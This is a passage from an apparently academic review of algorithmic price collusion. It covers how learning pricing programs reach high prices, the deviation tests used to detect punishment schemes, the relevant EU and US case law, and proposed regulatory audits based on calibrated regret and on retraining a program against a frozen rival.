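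Lock-in through ignorance is a less natural explanation for the high prices in the 2020 simulations. In the case that Calvano and his co-authors examined most closely, random exploration alone visited each cell about 20 times, after which the starting value made up less than 4% of the estimate. A Q-learning program that a firm had trained for a week would have explored far less, so its starting values would matter much more.

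### Price experiments that move together

Many sellers use bandit algorithms, which are simpler than Q-learning. A bandit algorithm tracks the average profit from each price but not rivals' prices, as if the seller were a monopolist. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) had two such algorithms compete. Both used the upper confidence bound (UCB) method, which adds a bonus to each price's average profit and charges the price with the highest total. The bonus is large for prices the algorithm has seldom tried.

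In one simulated market, production costs nothing, and a seller that charges p against a rival charging r sells 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6r units. The competitive price is 0.40 and the monopoly price is 0.80. After two million periods, prices were statistically indistinguishable from 0.40 when the profit figures were very noisy, and from 0.80 when they had very little noise.

The demand formula explains the difference. If the rival stays at 0.40 while a seller experiments, the seller loses 0.9 units of sales for each unit it adds to its price, and its best price is 0.40. If the rival happens to make the same changes at the same time, the seller sells 0.48 − 0.3p. Demand then looks only a third as sensitive to price, and 0.80 looks like the best price. UCB follows a fixed rule, so two copies that see nearly the same profits will try nearly the same prices, but noise makes their prices diverge.

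This route needs both sellers to use the same method. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, paired four kinds of bandit algorithm in five markets, with ten runs of 250,000 periods each. Prices rose far above the benchmark only when both sellers used UCB, and those results varied a lot between runs. Almost every other pairing ended close to the benchmark. With more than three sellers, UCB's effect shrank considerably. They also proved that, in the standard markets they considered, a family of algorithms that rarely choose prices with a poor average record converges to the competitive price or one next to it.

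Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, asked whether a firm would want to ignore its rivals in this way. Their sellers estimate demand from noisy sales data and charge the price that looks best, plus a small random change to keep learning. In one example, the competitive price is 1.56 and the collusive price is 2.08. Two sellers ignored each other's prices and shrank their random changes at a rate that suits a monopolist. Their prices ended near the competitive price in one simulation, near the collusive price in another and in between in a third, although only the random draws differed.

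If the random changes do not fade, prices converge to the competitive level, but the sellers keep losing money on the experiments. Sellers that include rivals' prices in their demand estimates avoid this loss and earn more than sellers that do not. When all sellers do this, the market reaches the competitive price. In this model, a firm that reached a high price because it ignored rivals' prices therefore has a reason to start including them, and doing so ends the high prices.

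### Traders that learn to be cautious

Calvano and his co-authors had made a similar point in 2020, writing that firms would quickly drop programs that grossly failed to optimise. A study of financial markets gives a reason to doubt this. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates speculators who know what an asset is worth and use Q-learning to decide how heavily to trade on that knowledge. Heavy trading moves the market price towards the true value and uses up the speculators' advantage. Speculators who all trade cautiously are like firms that all charge a high price.

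The trading programs earned above-competitive profits in two ways, depending on the market. Where other traders' random orders were small and prices did not follow the asset's value closely, the programs learned a price trigger. They traded cautiously until the market price strayed far from what cautious trading would produce, and then traded aggressively, which cut everyone's profits. This is collusion in the economic sense. Such a scheme provably cannot sustain itself when random orders are large or prices follow the asset's value closely. The programs did not learn one in those markets, but they still earned above-competitive profits.

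The cause was that the programs learned differently from good and bad luck. If an aggressive strategy loses heavily because of other people's random orders, the program lowers its estimate of the strategy's profit and stops using it, so the estimate stays low. If random orders make the strategy unusually profitable, the program keeps using it, and later results average out the luck. Aggressive strategies have more volatile profits, so the programs discard them more often. Dou and his co-authors call the price trigger "artificial intelligence" and this bias "artificial stupidity".

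Profits that depend on the price trigger look like profits that depend on the bias, but they respond differently when conditions change. Reducing the random orders raises the price-trigger profits and lowers the bias profits. Making the speculators more patient raises the price-trigger profits and hardly affects the bias profits.

Dou and colleagues doubt that a speculator would switch to a better algorithm, because its rivals would lose money and upgrade too, leaving everyone with minimal profits. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the label of stupidity. If firms keep a crude program because they fear that rivals would respond to a better one, the firms are following a reward-punishment scheme in their choice of software, even if the programs follow none in their trading. Simulations in which every trader runs the same algorithm cannot settle whether firms actually reason this way.

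### High prices when neither seller is making a mistake

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which competitors' prices are high without threats or errors, the two causes economists usually assume. Two sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to make, and a buyer willing to pay up to 1 takes the cheaper offer, so the competitive price is close to zero. One seller, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm, which over many rounds earns on average at least as much as the best single price would have earned against the prices the rival actually charged. The other seller, the optimiser, then chooses whatever pricing rule earns it the most.

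Suppose the optimiser draws a price at random between 0 and 1 in every round. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 0.50. A no-regret algorithm must end up charging about that. The optimiser then makes the sale whenever it draws a price below 0.50, and earns 0.125 on average. The learner earns 0.25, so the buyer pays 0.375 on average in a market where competition should push the price to almost nothing.

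The optimiser can do better by drawing its prices from a distribution in which the probability of charging more than p is c/p, for every p between some floor c and 1. The learner then earns c at any price in that range, so a tiny adjustment by the optimiser can make a price just below 1 the learner's best choice. The optimiser earns c × ln(1/c), which is highest when c is 1/e, or about 0.37. Each seller then earns about 0.37, and the average price is about 0.74 of the monopoly price. The researchers found the same figure numerically.

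Their theorem is more general but guarantees less. It covers any no-regret learner and any optimiser that earns at least as much as random pricing would. Both sellers then earn at least a fixed fraction of the monopoly profit, however finely the market divides prices. Random pricing already gives the optimiser such a fraction, for the reason just given. To earn that much, the optimiser must charge fairly high prices fairly often. The learner could have profited by charging a single price just below them, so its no-regret guarantee ensures that it earns a fixed fraction too. The fractions in the proof are small, about 1% for the optimiser.

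This is not collusion in the usual sense, because the optimiser draws its prices from the same distribution whatever the learner does, so it cannot punish the learner. The outcome also need not be a mistake by either seller. If the learner's algorithm meets a stricter standard, under which it could not have gained by replacing every use of one price with another, then neither seller can gain more than a negligible amount per round by switching to any other algorithm.

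The case is still closer to collusion than the absence of threats suggests. When the learner's price is just below 1, the optimiser could earn nearly 1 in that round by undercutting it slightly. It holds back because the learner would adapt and later profits would fall. The optimiser therefore has a lot of regret when the learner's past prices are held fixed, although it is not making a mistake. Unlike in a reward-punishment scheme, the learner follows a price cut because its own best price has fallen. The experts in the wood pulp case gave the same innocent explanation for the producers' behaviour.

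High prices in this model also depend on which pair of algorithms the two sellers use. When both use common no-regret algorithms of the kind that Bichler and his co-authors studied, prices fall to the competitive level.

### What brings prices back down

More random exploration reduces most of the errors described here. It brought the memoryless programs' prices close to cost, it breaks Banchio and Mantegazza's cycle, and it restores competition among sellers that ignore each other's prices. The trading programs are an exception, because their bias depends mainly on how quickly they forget old results and little on how much they explore. Exploration also costs the seller money and makes the market noisier for its rival, so a firm may explore less than competition requires.

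A finer price grid has a more limited effect. In the 2023 experiments, memoryless sellers that explored at random had already learned to undercut. Giving them 100 prices instead of 15 brought prices almost down to cost, because the lowest price above cost was now closer to it. With 100 prices, a program with memory would have to visit a million cells repeatedly instead of 3,375, so a finer grid without more exploration could make learning worse.

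Updating the program's estimates for every price at once, instead of only the one just charged, addresses the cause more directly, because the program learns what an undercut would have earned without trying it. Asker and his co-authors found that this made spurious collusion less likely, and Banchio and Mantegazza proved a similar result. But the seller must know enough about demand to calculate what other prices would have earned. Asker's programs could also still learn genuine collusion where memory and patience allowed it. In the no-regret model, the learner can already work out what each of its prices would have earned because it sees its rival's prices, yet the buyer still pays far more than the competitive price.

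## Punishment and the response to a price cut

Two sellers that keep prices high by mistake leave the same price records as two that do so to avoid retaliation, until one of them cuts its price. In a simulation, a researcher can force one program to undercut the other and record what the other does next. This deviation test became the main evidence that learning algorithms collude because the economic definition of collusion depends on what happens to a seller that departs from the high price.

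### How the test works

Calvano and colleagues ran the test in 2020 on pairs of Q-learning programs, the trial-and-error learners described in the previous section. They waited until neither program's pricing rule was changing and then:

1. let both programs charge the prices they had settled on;
2. forced one of them, for a single period, to charge the price that would earn it the most that day;
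3. handed control back, so that both programs again followed the rules they had learned;
4. recorded the prices that followed, and compared the cheater's discounted profit with what it would have earned without the cut.

When two pricing algorithms have settled on a price of 1.78, each seller earns 0.323 per period. A seller that undercuts the other for one period does best at a price of about 1.62, which earns it 0.355. In the next period, the rival drops its price to about 1.54 on average. The seller that cut first could return to 1.78, but its own pricing rule usually keeps its price low too. If both charge 1.54, each earns 0.250, so the first seller gains 0.032 from the cut and then loses 0.073 in the next period. In most cases, the low prices end after five to seven periods. Over 1,000 runs, the cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time and reduced the first seller's discounted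 profit by 3% to 4% on average.

When Calvano and colleagues applied the test in 2023 to programs that had reached high prices without memory or without patience, they found no punishment. Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) describes a newer learning method, proximal policy optimisation, that earned a profit gain above 80% within about 5,000 periods by charging high prices whatever its rival did. The test therefore separates programs that ignore a price cut from programs that respond to it. Researchers have since applied the analysis to other kinds of software, including pricing agents built on language models in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026).

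Cutting a price in response to a rival's cut is not necessarily punishment, though. If a rival charges 1.62, a seller that cares only about today's profit will charge about 1.54, which is what the programs charged on average. The initial drop alone is therefore not enough to tell retaliation from ordinary competition. The experts in the wood pulp case left the same ambiguity unresolved.

Other parts of the pattern do not look like ordinary competition. The rival dropped its price to about 1.54 regardless of the size of the forced cut, whereas a seller maximizing its immediate profit would charge anything from 1.59 after the smallest possible cut to 1.46 after the largest. Two such sellers would also keep following each other down to the competitive benchmark of 1.473 and stay there, but the programs raised their prices back to 1.78. Most of the debate is about why prices recovered.

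### The same pattern without a scheme

Den Boer and colleagues built a pair of pricing rules that passes the test although one of the sellers is making a mistake. They used the two-price market from the previous section, in which a seller earns 0.338 when both charge the high price, 0.223 when both charge the low one, and 0.368 when it undercuts. Call the sellers A and B:

- A charges the high price, except right after a period in which A was low and B was high.
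- B charges the high price, except right after a period in which B was high and A was low.

If A is forced to cut its price, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. A earns 0.368 and then 0.223, instead of 0.338 twice, so the cut loses money at any discount factor above 0.27. The test counts this pattern as punishment. But if B cuts its price, A does not respond. B could earn 0.368 in every period by always charging the low price, and it charges the high price only because it has not learned this.

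Two sellers with a real reward-punishment scheme can produce the same prices and profits as the faulty pair in every period after A is forced to cut its price. One such scheme is win-stay, lose-shift, in which a seller charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price in the last period, and the low price otherwise. When both sellers use this rule and the discount factor is above 0.27, neither can gain by switching to another rule.

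A researcher who also forced B to cut its price would expose the faulty pair, so the example is mainly an argument against testing only one seller. With two prices, there are only 256 possible pairs of rules, so a researcher can check them all for errors like B's, but with the 15 prices used in the 2020 simulations, the number of pairs has 530 digits, which is too many to check.

Den Boer and colleagues also counted how often real collusive schemes appear. In 1,000 simulations with two prices, 41% of the pairs ended with both sellers using win-stay, lose-shift. Another 2.4% ended with both using grim trigger, which responds to any departure from the high price by charging the low price forever. In about 53%, at least one seller could have done better by using a different rule. Both sellers still charged the high price about 75% of the time, so many of the high prices were not supported by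 a collusive equilibrium. Slower learning with more exploration raised the share of real schemes only to about 55%.

These figures show that Q-learning often, but not always, learns to collude. Other studies of simple markets had similar results. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful programs learned win-stay, lose-shift, and the program in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) settled on a rule that punishes a departure for one period. Chica and colleagues derived conditions under which Q-learning settles on grim trigger, or on a rule that drops to the competitive price after a cut and then raises the price back step by step.

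### Punishing a rival for charging more

A seller trying to deter undercutting has no need to react when a rival raises its price. If both sellers charge 1.78 and one moves to 1.925, the other's profit rises from 0.323 to 0.395. Yet in the same simulated market, Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises also set off price wars. They call this behaviour "admissible in equilibrium", which means that two profit-maximising sellers could both follow such a rule, but they note that documented human cartels do not behave this way. They also found that programs can settle on outcomes worse than the competitive benchmark and punish departures from them, although a cartel would be unlikely to enforce such outcomes.

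Calvano and colleagues replied in 2023 that the programs are still genuinely colluding when they punish price rises as well as cuts, because standard collusive equilibria do the same. Under grim trigger, for example, sellers punish any departure from the collusive price, including a rise. This threat doesn't reduce profits, since no seller wants to raise its price alone and so nobody triggers it. Calvano and colleagues concede it is puzzling that programs that learn only by trial and error end up punishing higher prices.

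The reply shows that programs that punish price rises can still be colluding. But the deviation test is still weaker than before, because a program that responds to every disturbance with low prices may not have learned to do so to deter price cuts.

### Meeting a new opponent

Firms would probably train a pricing program in a simulation before letting it set real prices, and in the market it would meet a rival it had never played. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) trained pairs of Q-learning programs separately, switched off learning, and then matched programs from different pairs. Within the original pairs, the average profit gain was between 0.70 and 0.87, and prices showed the familiar drop and return after a forced cut. In the new pairs, the programs played close to the competitive benchmark on average, and prices did not recover however long they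 kept playing. When the new rival also had different costs, the profit gain fell by 72% on average.

Each program learned a rule suited to the particular opponent it trained against. Two pairs that had settled on the same high price could respond quite differently to a price cut, so a program from one pair did not react in the way a program from the other had adapted to.

With learning switched back on, collusion recovered to a fairly high level, but only after a very long time. Something similar happened in the 2020 simulations, where learning stayed on throughout. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% after re-matching, then rose to somewhat below its earlier level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

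Eschenbaum and colleagues found that high prices could survive a change of opponent if each pricing program was given only its own last price, not its rival's. The programs then learned simpler rules, which worked almost as well against new opponents as against the ones they had trained with. In some markets, mainly those with higher costs, these rules also kept profits high. But a program with fixed rules cannot retaliate against a price cut if it has no information about its rival's price. These surviving high prices were therefore not collusion in the economic sense.

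Pricing algorithms that fail to collude with unfamiliar rivals may still have been colluding with the ones they trained with, because whether undercutting is unprofitable depends on both sellers' rules. Two managers who have worked out an understanding over ten years could not expect it to work with a newcomer either. Re-matching algorithms with new rivals measures how far the results from training carry over to a real market, and with fixed rules they hardly do.

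### An audit of 1,024 trained pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) combined these objections into one set of checks in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* and added some more. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in the 2020 market for two million periods each, then froze the rules and ran every check on the same pairs. The average collusion index, measured in prices, was 0.668.

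The original pattern held up in almost all of the 1,024 pairs. After a forced cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 of them, by 0.30 on average, and in 1,006 both prices later returned to their old path. The return took 4.7 periods on average. These pair-by-pair counts answer the objection by Den Boer and colleagues that the averages published in 2020 could hide very different behaviour in individual runs.

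The audit then tested what kind of rule lay behind the pattern.

When the researchers forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level of 1.925, the rival's price fell to about 1.51 in 960 of the pairs, and then both prices returned as before. This confirms Epivent and Lambin's result and shows that the rival's response is not aimed only at undercutting.

The researchers matched each of the 2,048 programs with a scripted opponent that followed grim trigger, starting at a cooperative price and switching to the low price for ever once undercut. Within four periods, 77% of the programs undercut it, and they never got cooperation back. This rules out a general ability to recognise a threat and respect it. It is weaker evidence about the original pairs, since the scripted opponent put each program in situations that it had seldom met in training.

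If the pricing programs were simply adjusting to their rivals' prices, they should respond to a higher rival price by raising their own. The correlation between each program's learned responses and the responses that would earn it the most in the current period averaged only 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84, so the learned rules do not look like ordinary competition either.

A return to the old price after a price cut is weak evidence of collusion, because programs with random rules also return most of the time. Once the rules are frozen, each combination of last period's prices leads to exactly one next combination. There are only 225 combinations, so prices must eventually repeat. In 914 pairs of programs, or 89%, all 225 combinations led to the same final prices or repeating cycle, so these pairs return to their old path after any disturbance to prices. When the researchers filled the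 programs' tables with random numbers, prices returned to where they had been in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained programs. Training made the return faster, at about 5 periods instead of 14, and more often brought prices back to a high level.

The researchers wrote two punishment rules by hand and stored them in tables the same size as the programs' own. Both rules worked as intended, so the programs had enough room to represent a clean punishment scheme.

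With learning turned off, matching programs from different pairs lowered the collusion index from 0.669 to 0.134. The index was almost the same, 0.138, when both programs came from pairs that had settled on the same price.

The researchers treat the check on whether prices return as the pivotal one, but a return does not show that punishment is absent. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) examines all 101 equilibria of a three-price version of the market. In the equilibria it uses as examples of sustained high prices, every departure leads first to a period in which both sellers charge the competitive price and then back to the high price. All nine price combinations therefore lead to the same outcome, as they do in 89% of the audited pairs. Across the full set, equilibria with higher profits tended to have more price combinations leading to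 the main outcome. It is more useful to check how prices return, and in particular whether the cheater goes through a period of low profits in which it loses more than it gained.

Calvano and colleagues had already considered in 2020 whether prices might return mechanically after a cut. They noted that after a small forced cut, both programs cut their prices further before raising them again. They argued that a punishment would overshoot like this, but a stable system drifting back to its resting point would not. This argument works against a system that moves back smoothly, but a learned table need not be smooth, because neighbouring cells can hold very different prices. The audit found little order in the tables away from the usual path.

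### One cut, or the best possible plan

In their audit, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the 2020 profit calculation and confirmed its result. A one-period price cut lost money in 946 pairs, or 92%. The algorithm that cut its price gained 0.035 at first and lost 0.208 afterwards.

They then calculated how much a seller could earn if it knew its rival's frozen table and planned every later price too. Because the rival's rule is fixed, this is a one-player problem with 225 situations, which a computer can solve exactly. On average, the best plan earned 17.5% more than the program's own rule. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already doing as well as possible, and only one pair had two such programs.

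The gain is large for this market. Two sellers that both charge 1.78 earn 0.323 each, and undercutting a rival that never reacted would raise a seller's profit by only 10%. Some of the larger gains must therefore come from pairs that had settled on unequal prices, or from plans that lead the rival to raise its price.

These numbers seem to contradict the 2020 paper, which reported that programs lost only 0.2% of their profit on average by not playing optimally, and that neither program could improve on its usual path in about half the runs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the difference to the earlier method, which, as they read it, let a program change one price but then required it to return to its learned rule.

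A program can pass that check and still be far from its best plan. After a cut, its learned rule takes it through situations it seldom visited in training, where it chooses poorly and a planner would choose differently at each step. The 2020 figures are consistent with this. The average loss across all 225 situations was 1.8%, nine times the loss on the usual path, and such losses can accumulate over many steps. But the 2020 paper describes its benchmark as the best response to the rival's rule. If that calculation did allow a full plan, the two studies conflict, and the difference in training would have to explain why their results differ.

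Differences in training explain part of it. The audit reset the market every 10,000 periods and stopped at a fixed time, while the 2020 programs trained until their rules were stable. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs under the original conditions, the one-period cut lost money in all five, but the best plan still gained 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to estimate the usual size of the gap.

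The audit is also limited to one method, one demand formula, 15 prices and a discount factor of 0.95. Frick's simulations of soft actor-critic, a more modern method, show that results may differ in other settings. These programs set any price within a range and learned in about 50,000 periods. The one-period price cut was unprofitable in 36% of Frick's tests, a much lower share than for Q-learning. Where it was profitable, the gain was usually at most about 1%. Frick did not compute the best longer plan, so the audit's most important comparison is missing for these programs.

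The two sides agree on most of the facts. They disagree about which departures must be unprofitable before high prices count as collusion.

| Departure from the learned rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut the price for one period, then return to the rule | Lost money in over 95% of cases for Calvano and colleagues and in 92% of pairs for Lopes de Moraes and De Losso |
| Make the best single change on the usual path, then return to the rule | Gained 0.2% on average in 2020, if the audit's reading of the method is right |
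| Follow the best plan against the rival's frozen rule | Gained 17.5% on average, or 10.4% in the five retrained pairs |
| Replace the program with a different learning method | Gained when sellers were very patient, made no difference at a discount factor of 0.95 |

The last row comes from den Boer and colleagues, who argue that firms choose algorithms, not individual prices. They let a Q-learning seller compete with one that used Exp3, a standard method that picks prices at random but favours those with a good record. At a discount factor of 0.9999, switching from Q-learning to Exp3 raised a seller's profit gain, calculated from discounted profits, from 0.49 to 0.62 and lowered its rival's to 0.26. But at the end of the period they measured, the Q-learning program was still picking about 70% of its prices at random. The result is a good reason not to use such a slow learner, but it does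 not show that a seller could exploit the rule the program eventually learns.

In simulations with random exploration, Calvano and colleagues found that prices rose only when the programs gave weight to future profit, as we would expect if the threat of punishment kept prices high. This is a strong point in their favor, because an account based purely on error has to explain why that weight should matter so much. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that retaliation may help to keep prices stable against simple cuts. But they claim that it does not protect the high price from a seller that plans ahead, and that the price survives because no seller tries the profitable departures from it.

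The tests at both ends of the table seem wrong for a real market. A one-period cut is too easy a test, since a manager who tries a lower price will usually keep it for more than an hour. The exact best plan is too hard, because no firm has its rival's table. A better test would let a seller try lasting cuts, as den Boer and colleagues recommend, or learn from experience against a rival whose rule stays fixed. The 2020 study found a similar price pattern after cuts that lasted five periods. However, *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* reports that a program can learn to exploit a rival's fixed collusive strategy, using a more complex plan than a single undercut. This suggests that an ordinary learning program can find at least some of the profitable departures, although a real rival would keep learning in the meantime.

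### What retaliation proves in law

European merger control comes closest to using the economist's test. In *Airtours plc v Commission* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance reviewed the Commission's decision to block a merger between two British package holiday companies. The Commission had argued that the three large operators left after the merger would be able to restrict the number of holidays on sale without any agreement. The Court required such a finding to show that each firm can see what the others are doing, that the firms have a lasting reason not to depart from the common policy, and that competitors and customers cannot undermine it.

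The second condition requires deterrence. The Commission had to show that departing from the common policy would not be worthwhile for any of the firms, though it did not have to identify a specific punishment of a specific severity. The Court found the evidence inadequate and annulled the decision. Tour operators plan their capacity many months before the season, so it was doubtful that rivals could respond quickly enough to a firm that offered more holidays.

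The Court did not say which departures must be unprofitable, so the dispute over the simulations would also arise in a merger case. A company defending a merger could point to the audit, in which 94% of the programs had a better plan available. The Commission could answer that the obvious departure, a brief price cut, nearly always lost money. In 2008 the European Court of Justice approved the *Airtours* conditions in a case about the merger of Sony's and Bertelsmann's music businesses, but warned against checking each condition mechanically without considering how the coordination as a whole would work.

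In merger control, authorities assess whether coordination is likely to last, so they have to consider what would sustain it. In a cartel case, they have to establish whether the firms agreed or concerted with one another, and even an algorithm that passed every test in the table would be evidence only of tacit collusion.

A price war is also poor evidence of collusion by itself, because competition produces price wars too. The US Supreme Court considered an alleged punishment in *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993). Liggett, which had introduced cheap generic cigarettes, claimed that Brown & Williamson had started a price war to force Liggett to raise its prices and so restore the industry's high margins. The Court accepted that a jury could find that Brown & Williamson had intended this and had sold below cost for about 18 months. Liggett still lost, because the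 evidence did not show that the cigarette companies could have coordinated well enough afterwards for Brown & Williamson to recover its losses. The case was about predatory pricing, not conspiracy, but it shows how much the Court doubted that firms could discipline each other through prices alone.

Threats are much stronger evidence of collusion when one competitor makes them to another. In *United States v. Andreas* (2000), the Seventh Circuit upheld the convictions of two Archer Daniels Midland executives for fixing the price and sales volumes of lysine, an additive in animal feed. In a meeting that the FBI recorded on video, one of them, Michael Andreas, had told a Japanese competitor that his company would flood the market if the producers could not agree on how to divide it.

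## Evidence from inside the algorithm: code, records and stated reasons

Prosecutors could prove the lysine cartel because a hidden camera recorded its members talking. Pricing programs leave other evidence: a rule that someone can test, often a log of prices and sales, and sometimes written notes about what to do next. How much an investigator can learn depends on which of these they can obtain. Eschenbaum and Meylahn classify detection methods by the access each one requires, and a seller's own records add a further level to their scheme.

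| What the investigator has | What it can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Price histories | What each seller charged | How a program would have responded to prices that nobody charged |
| One seller's records of prices, sales and the probability of each price | Whether other prices would have earned that seller more | Why the seller did not charge them |
| The trained pricing rules | How each program responds to any recent prices | How the program came to respond that way |
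| Code, settings and training data | How the rule arose, and whether it arises again under other settings | Often the reason for a particular price, if the program is a large neural network |

More access to a pricing algorithm is not always more useful. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) point out in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that reading code requires expensive experts, may expose trade secrets and reveals little about a neural network. Running the program on invented inputs covers only a small part of the conditions it will face in the market. A firm could also hide collusive behaviour from such tests, as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. Investigators do sometimes obtain source code, as with Yardi's rent-setting software, but most proposals for routine auditing require less access.

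### Auditing a seller's records

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose to audit the data that a program records while it sets real prices. They treat a seller as competing if its prices are close to the most profitable ones, given what its rivals charged. To measure the distance they use calibrated regret. The auditor takes all the rounds in which the seller charged a particular price and works out how much more it would have earned by charging some other price in those same rounds. Adding up the gains for every price gives

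regret = (1/T) × Σ_p max_q Σ_t π_t(p) × [(q − c) × x_t(q) − (p − c) × x_t(p)].

Here T is the number of rounds, c is the seller's cost, π_t(p) is the probability that it charged p in round t, and x_t(q) is the quantity it would have sold at price q. If both sellers in the simulated market always charge 1.925, each has a regret of 0.074, which is what it would have gained by undercutting the other. If both always charge 1.473, each has zero regret.

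Calibrated regret treats each price separately because sellers often know something about demand. Hotels in a business district, for example, charge more on weekdays without colluding. A weaker measure, which compares the seller's profit with that of the best single price, can miss collusion by a well-informed seller. In one example, a seller can recognise buyers who value both products at less than 0.50. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same price as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so its regret on the weaker measure is zero. But its calibrated regret is positive, because whenever it charged 0.66, it would have earned more at 0.60.

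The auditor has to estimate what the seller would have sold at prices it did not charge, so the seller must choose its prices partly at random and record the probabilities. Suppose it had a 2% chance of charging 1.66 in some round, charged it, and sold 0.5 units. The auditor records 0.5 / 0.02 = 25 units for that price in that round, and zero in every round when the seller charged something else. Over many rounds the average is correct. The seller passes if its estimated regret plus a margin for error is no more than twice a target set by the regulator. The margin is large when the seller has rarely tried some prices, so it cannot pass by withholding information.

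A well-designed algorithm can meet the requirement by occasionally charging a random price, but this can be expensive. With 15 prices and a minimum probability of 1% for each, 15% of all prices would be random. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removed the need to try every price. Its auditor assumes that a seller would have sold as much at an untried price as it did at the next lower price it tried, or would have sold to every buyer if it tried no lower price. A seller that competes perfectly by charging 1.473 in every round would fail, because the auditor would assume that it could have sold just as much at 1.925. The researchers accept this because they think a seller should have to show that it is competing.

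The amount of data required is a bigger obstacle. Suppose a seller uses 15 prices, charges each at least 1% of the time, and the target regret is 1% of the highest price. The original test would then need about 400 billion rounds for its proven guarantee to hold at 95% confidence. That is a worst-case figure, and the team's own simulation ran for a million rounds, but they concede that the method suits online markets with very frequent sales.

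### Costs that the auditor does not know

If the regulator knows only a range for the seller's cost, it uses the cost in that range that makes the regret smallest. This creates false negatives. In the simulated market, where the true cost is 1, a seller charging 1.70 against a rival at 1.70 looks as if it is competing with a cost of about 1.26. Even the monopoly price would look competitive if the cost were about 1.53.

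Hartline, Wang and Zhang showed that this can happen with an ordinary learning program. They ran two Q-learning programs with no memory of past prices against each other 100 times, for a million rounds each time. The sellers' costs were 0.10 and 0.20, and their competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55. In most runs the programs settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65. Using the first seller's true cost of 0.10, its estimated regret was about 0.012, twice an example threshold of 0.006. Using a cost of 0.30, it was about 0.003. A regulator that thought 0.30 plausible would have passed a seller whose price was 20% above the competitive level.

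Both programs in this experiment had the correct costs, but a firm could deliberately enter false costs. One remedy the researchers suggest is to make vendors of pricing software log the costs their customers enter, which would leave the regulator with a much narrower range of costs to consider.

Since these programs could not remember past prices, their high prices were spurious collusion. Sellers with a real reward-punishment scheme would also have high regret, because each gives up immediate profit. The audit can therefore show that a seller is not charging its most profitable price given what its rivals did, but not whether fear of retaliation is the reason. Hartline and colleagues think this matters little for a rule requiring every seller to pass the audit, because good algorithms are readily available and a seller has no sensible reason to use a bad one. *The Economics of No-Regret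 Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes a standard way to convert any algorithm with low regret on the weaker measure into one with low calibrated regret. This is a reasonable argument for a regulation, but a much weaker reason to infer past collusion from a failed audit, because using a poor algorithm was legal.

### Retraining one program against a frozen rival

Another test relies on the idea that a program able to learn to collude may also be able to learn to exploit a colluding rival. In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Matteo Courthoud let two Q-learning programs settle on high prices, froze one of them, and made the other start exploring again from scratch. The retrained program found a strategy that earned more. When Courthoud repeated the test against a rival that always charged the competitive price, the retrained program kept charging the competitive price too.

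No firm would want to retrain its program in a live market, and freezing the rivals requires control of their software. Courthoud therefore also tried a version that uses only one seller's past data. For every combination of recent prices and next price, it takes the latest profit and the prices that followed, then calculates the best pricing rule from them. Where the programs had been colluding, the new rule set more competitive prices. But the data are noisy, and the new rule did not earn significantly more when the programs observed each other's prices. Combinations that rarely occurred are a particular problem, since the latest observation may date from when the rival was still learning.

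A more basic problem with the retraining test is that a perfect collusive scheme would pass it. If two patient sellers both follow win-stay, lose-shift, retraining would find no more profitable strategy for either. In the two-price simulations by den Boer and colleagues, a perfect retraining test would have cleared the 43% of pairs that had learned a real collusive equilibrium and flagged the 53% in which at least one seller was making a mistake. The test works on Q-learning programs with 15 prices largely because, as the audit of 1,024 pairs found, their schemes are seldom best responses.

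The test can also flag competition as collusion. Suppose the frozen rival charges whatever earns it the most today, given the other seller's last price. A retrained program would learn that if it charges about 1.65, the rival will raise its price to about 1.55. The program would then earn 0.237, about 6% more than the 0.223 it earns when both charge 1.473. The direction of the change still helps to tell the cases apart here, because this program would raise its price, while Courthoud's retrained programs moved towards more competitive prices.

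Retraining is more useful alongside the regret audit. If a seller whose cost is known fails the audit but cannot improve through retraining, it is giving up profit today and has no better long-run strategy. Its rival's response must be keeping it from cutting its price. This rules out a simple failure to learn, but it doesn't show whether the rival would punish a price cut or just follow the price down.

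### The graph of a pricing rule

Eschenbaum and Meylahn assume that the investigator can query frozen copies of the sellers' programs without seeing their code. For every combination of last period's prices, the investigator records what both programs would charge next. The results form a graph in which each of the 225 combinations in the 15-price market has one arrow pointing to the next combination. Following the arrows eventually leads to prices that stay the same or to a repeating cycle, as in the audit of 1,024 pairs.

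The method looks for a bottleneck on the way back to the main outcome after a departure, such as the punishment state in a reward-punishment scheme. If both sellers always charge the competitive price, there is no bottleneck, because every starting point leads straight to that price. In their three-price game, which has nine price combinations, the researchers counted how many starting points pass through the busiest intermediate state. The count was 1 in every equilibrium with a competitive main outcome, and between 5 and 8 in every equilibrium that sustained the monopoly price.

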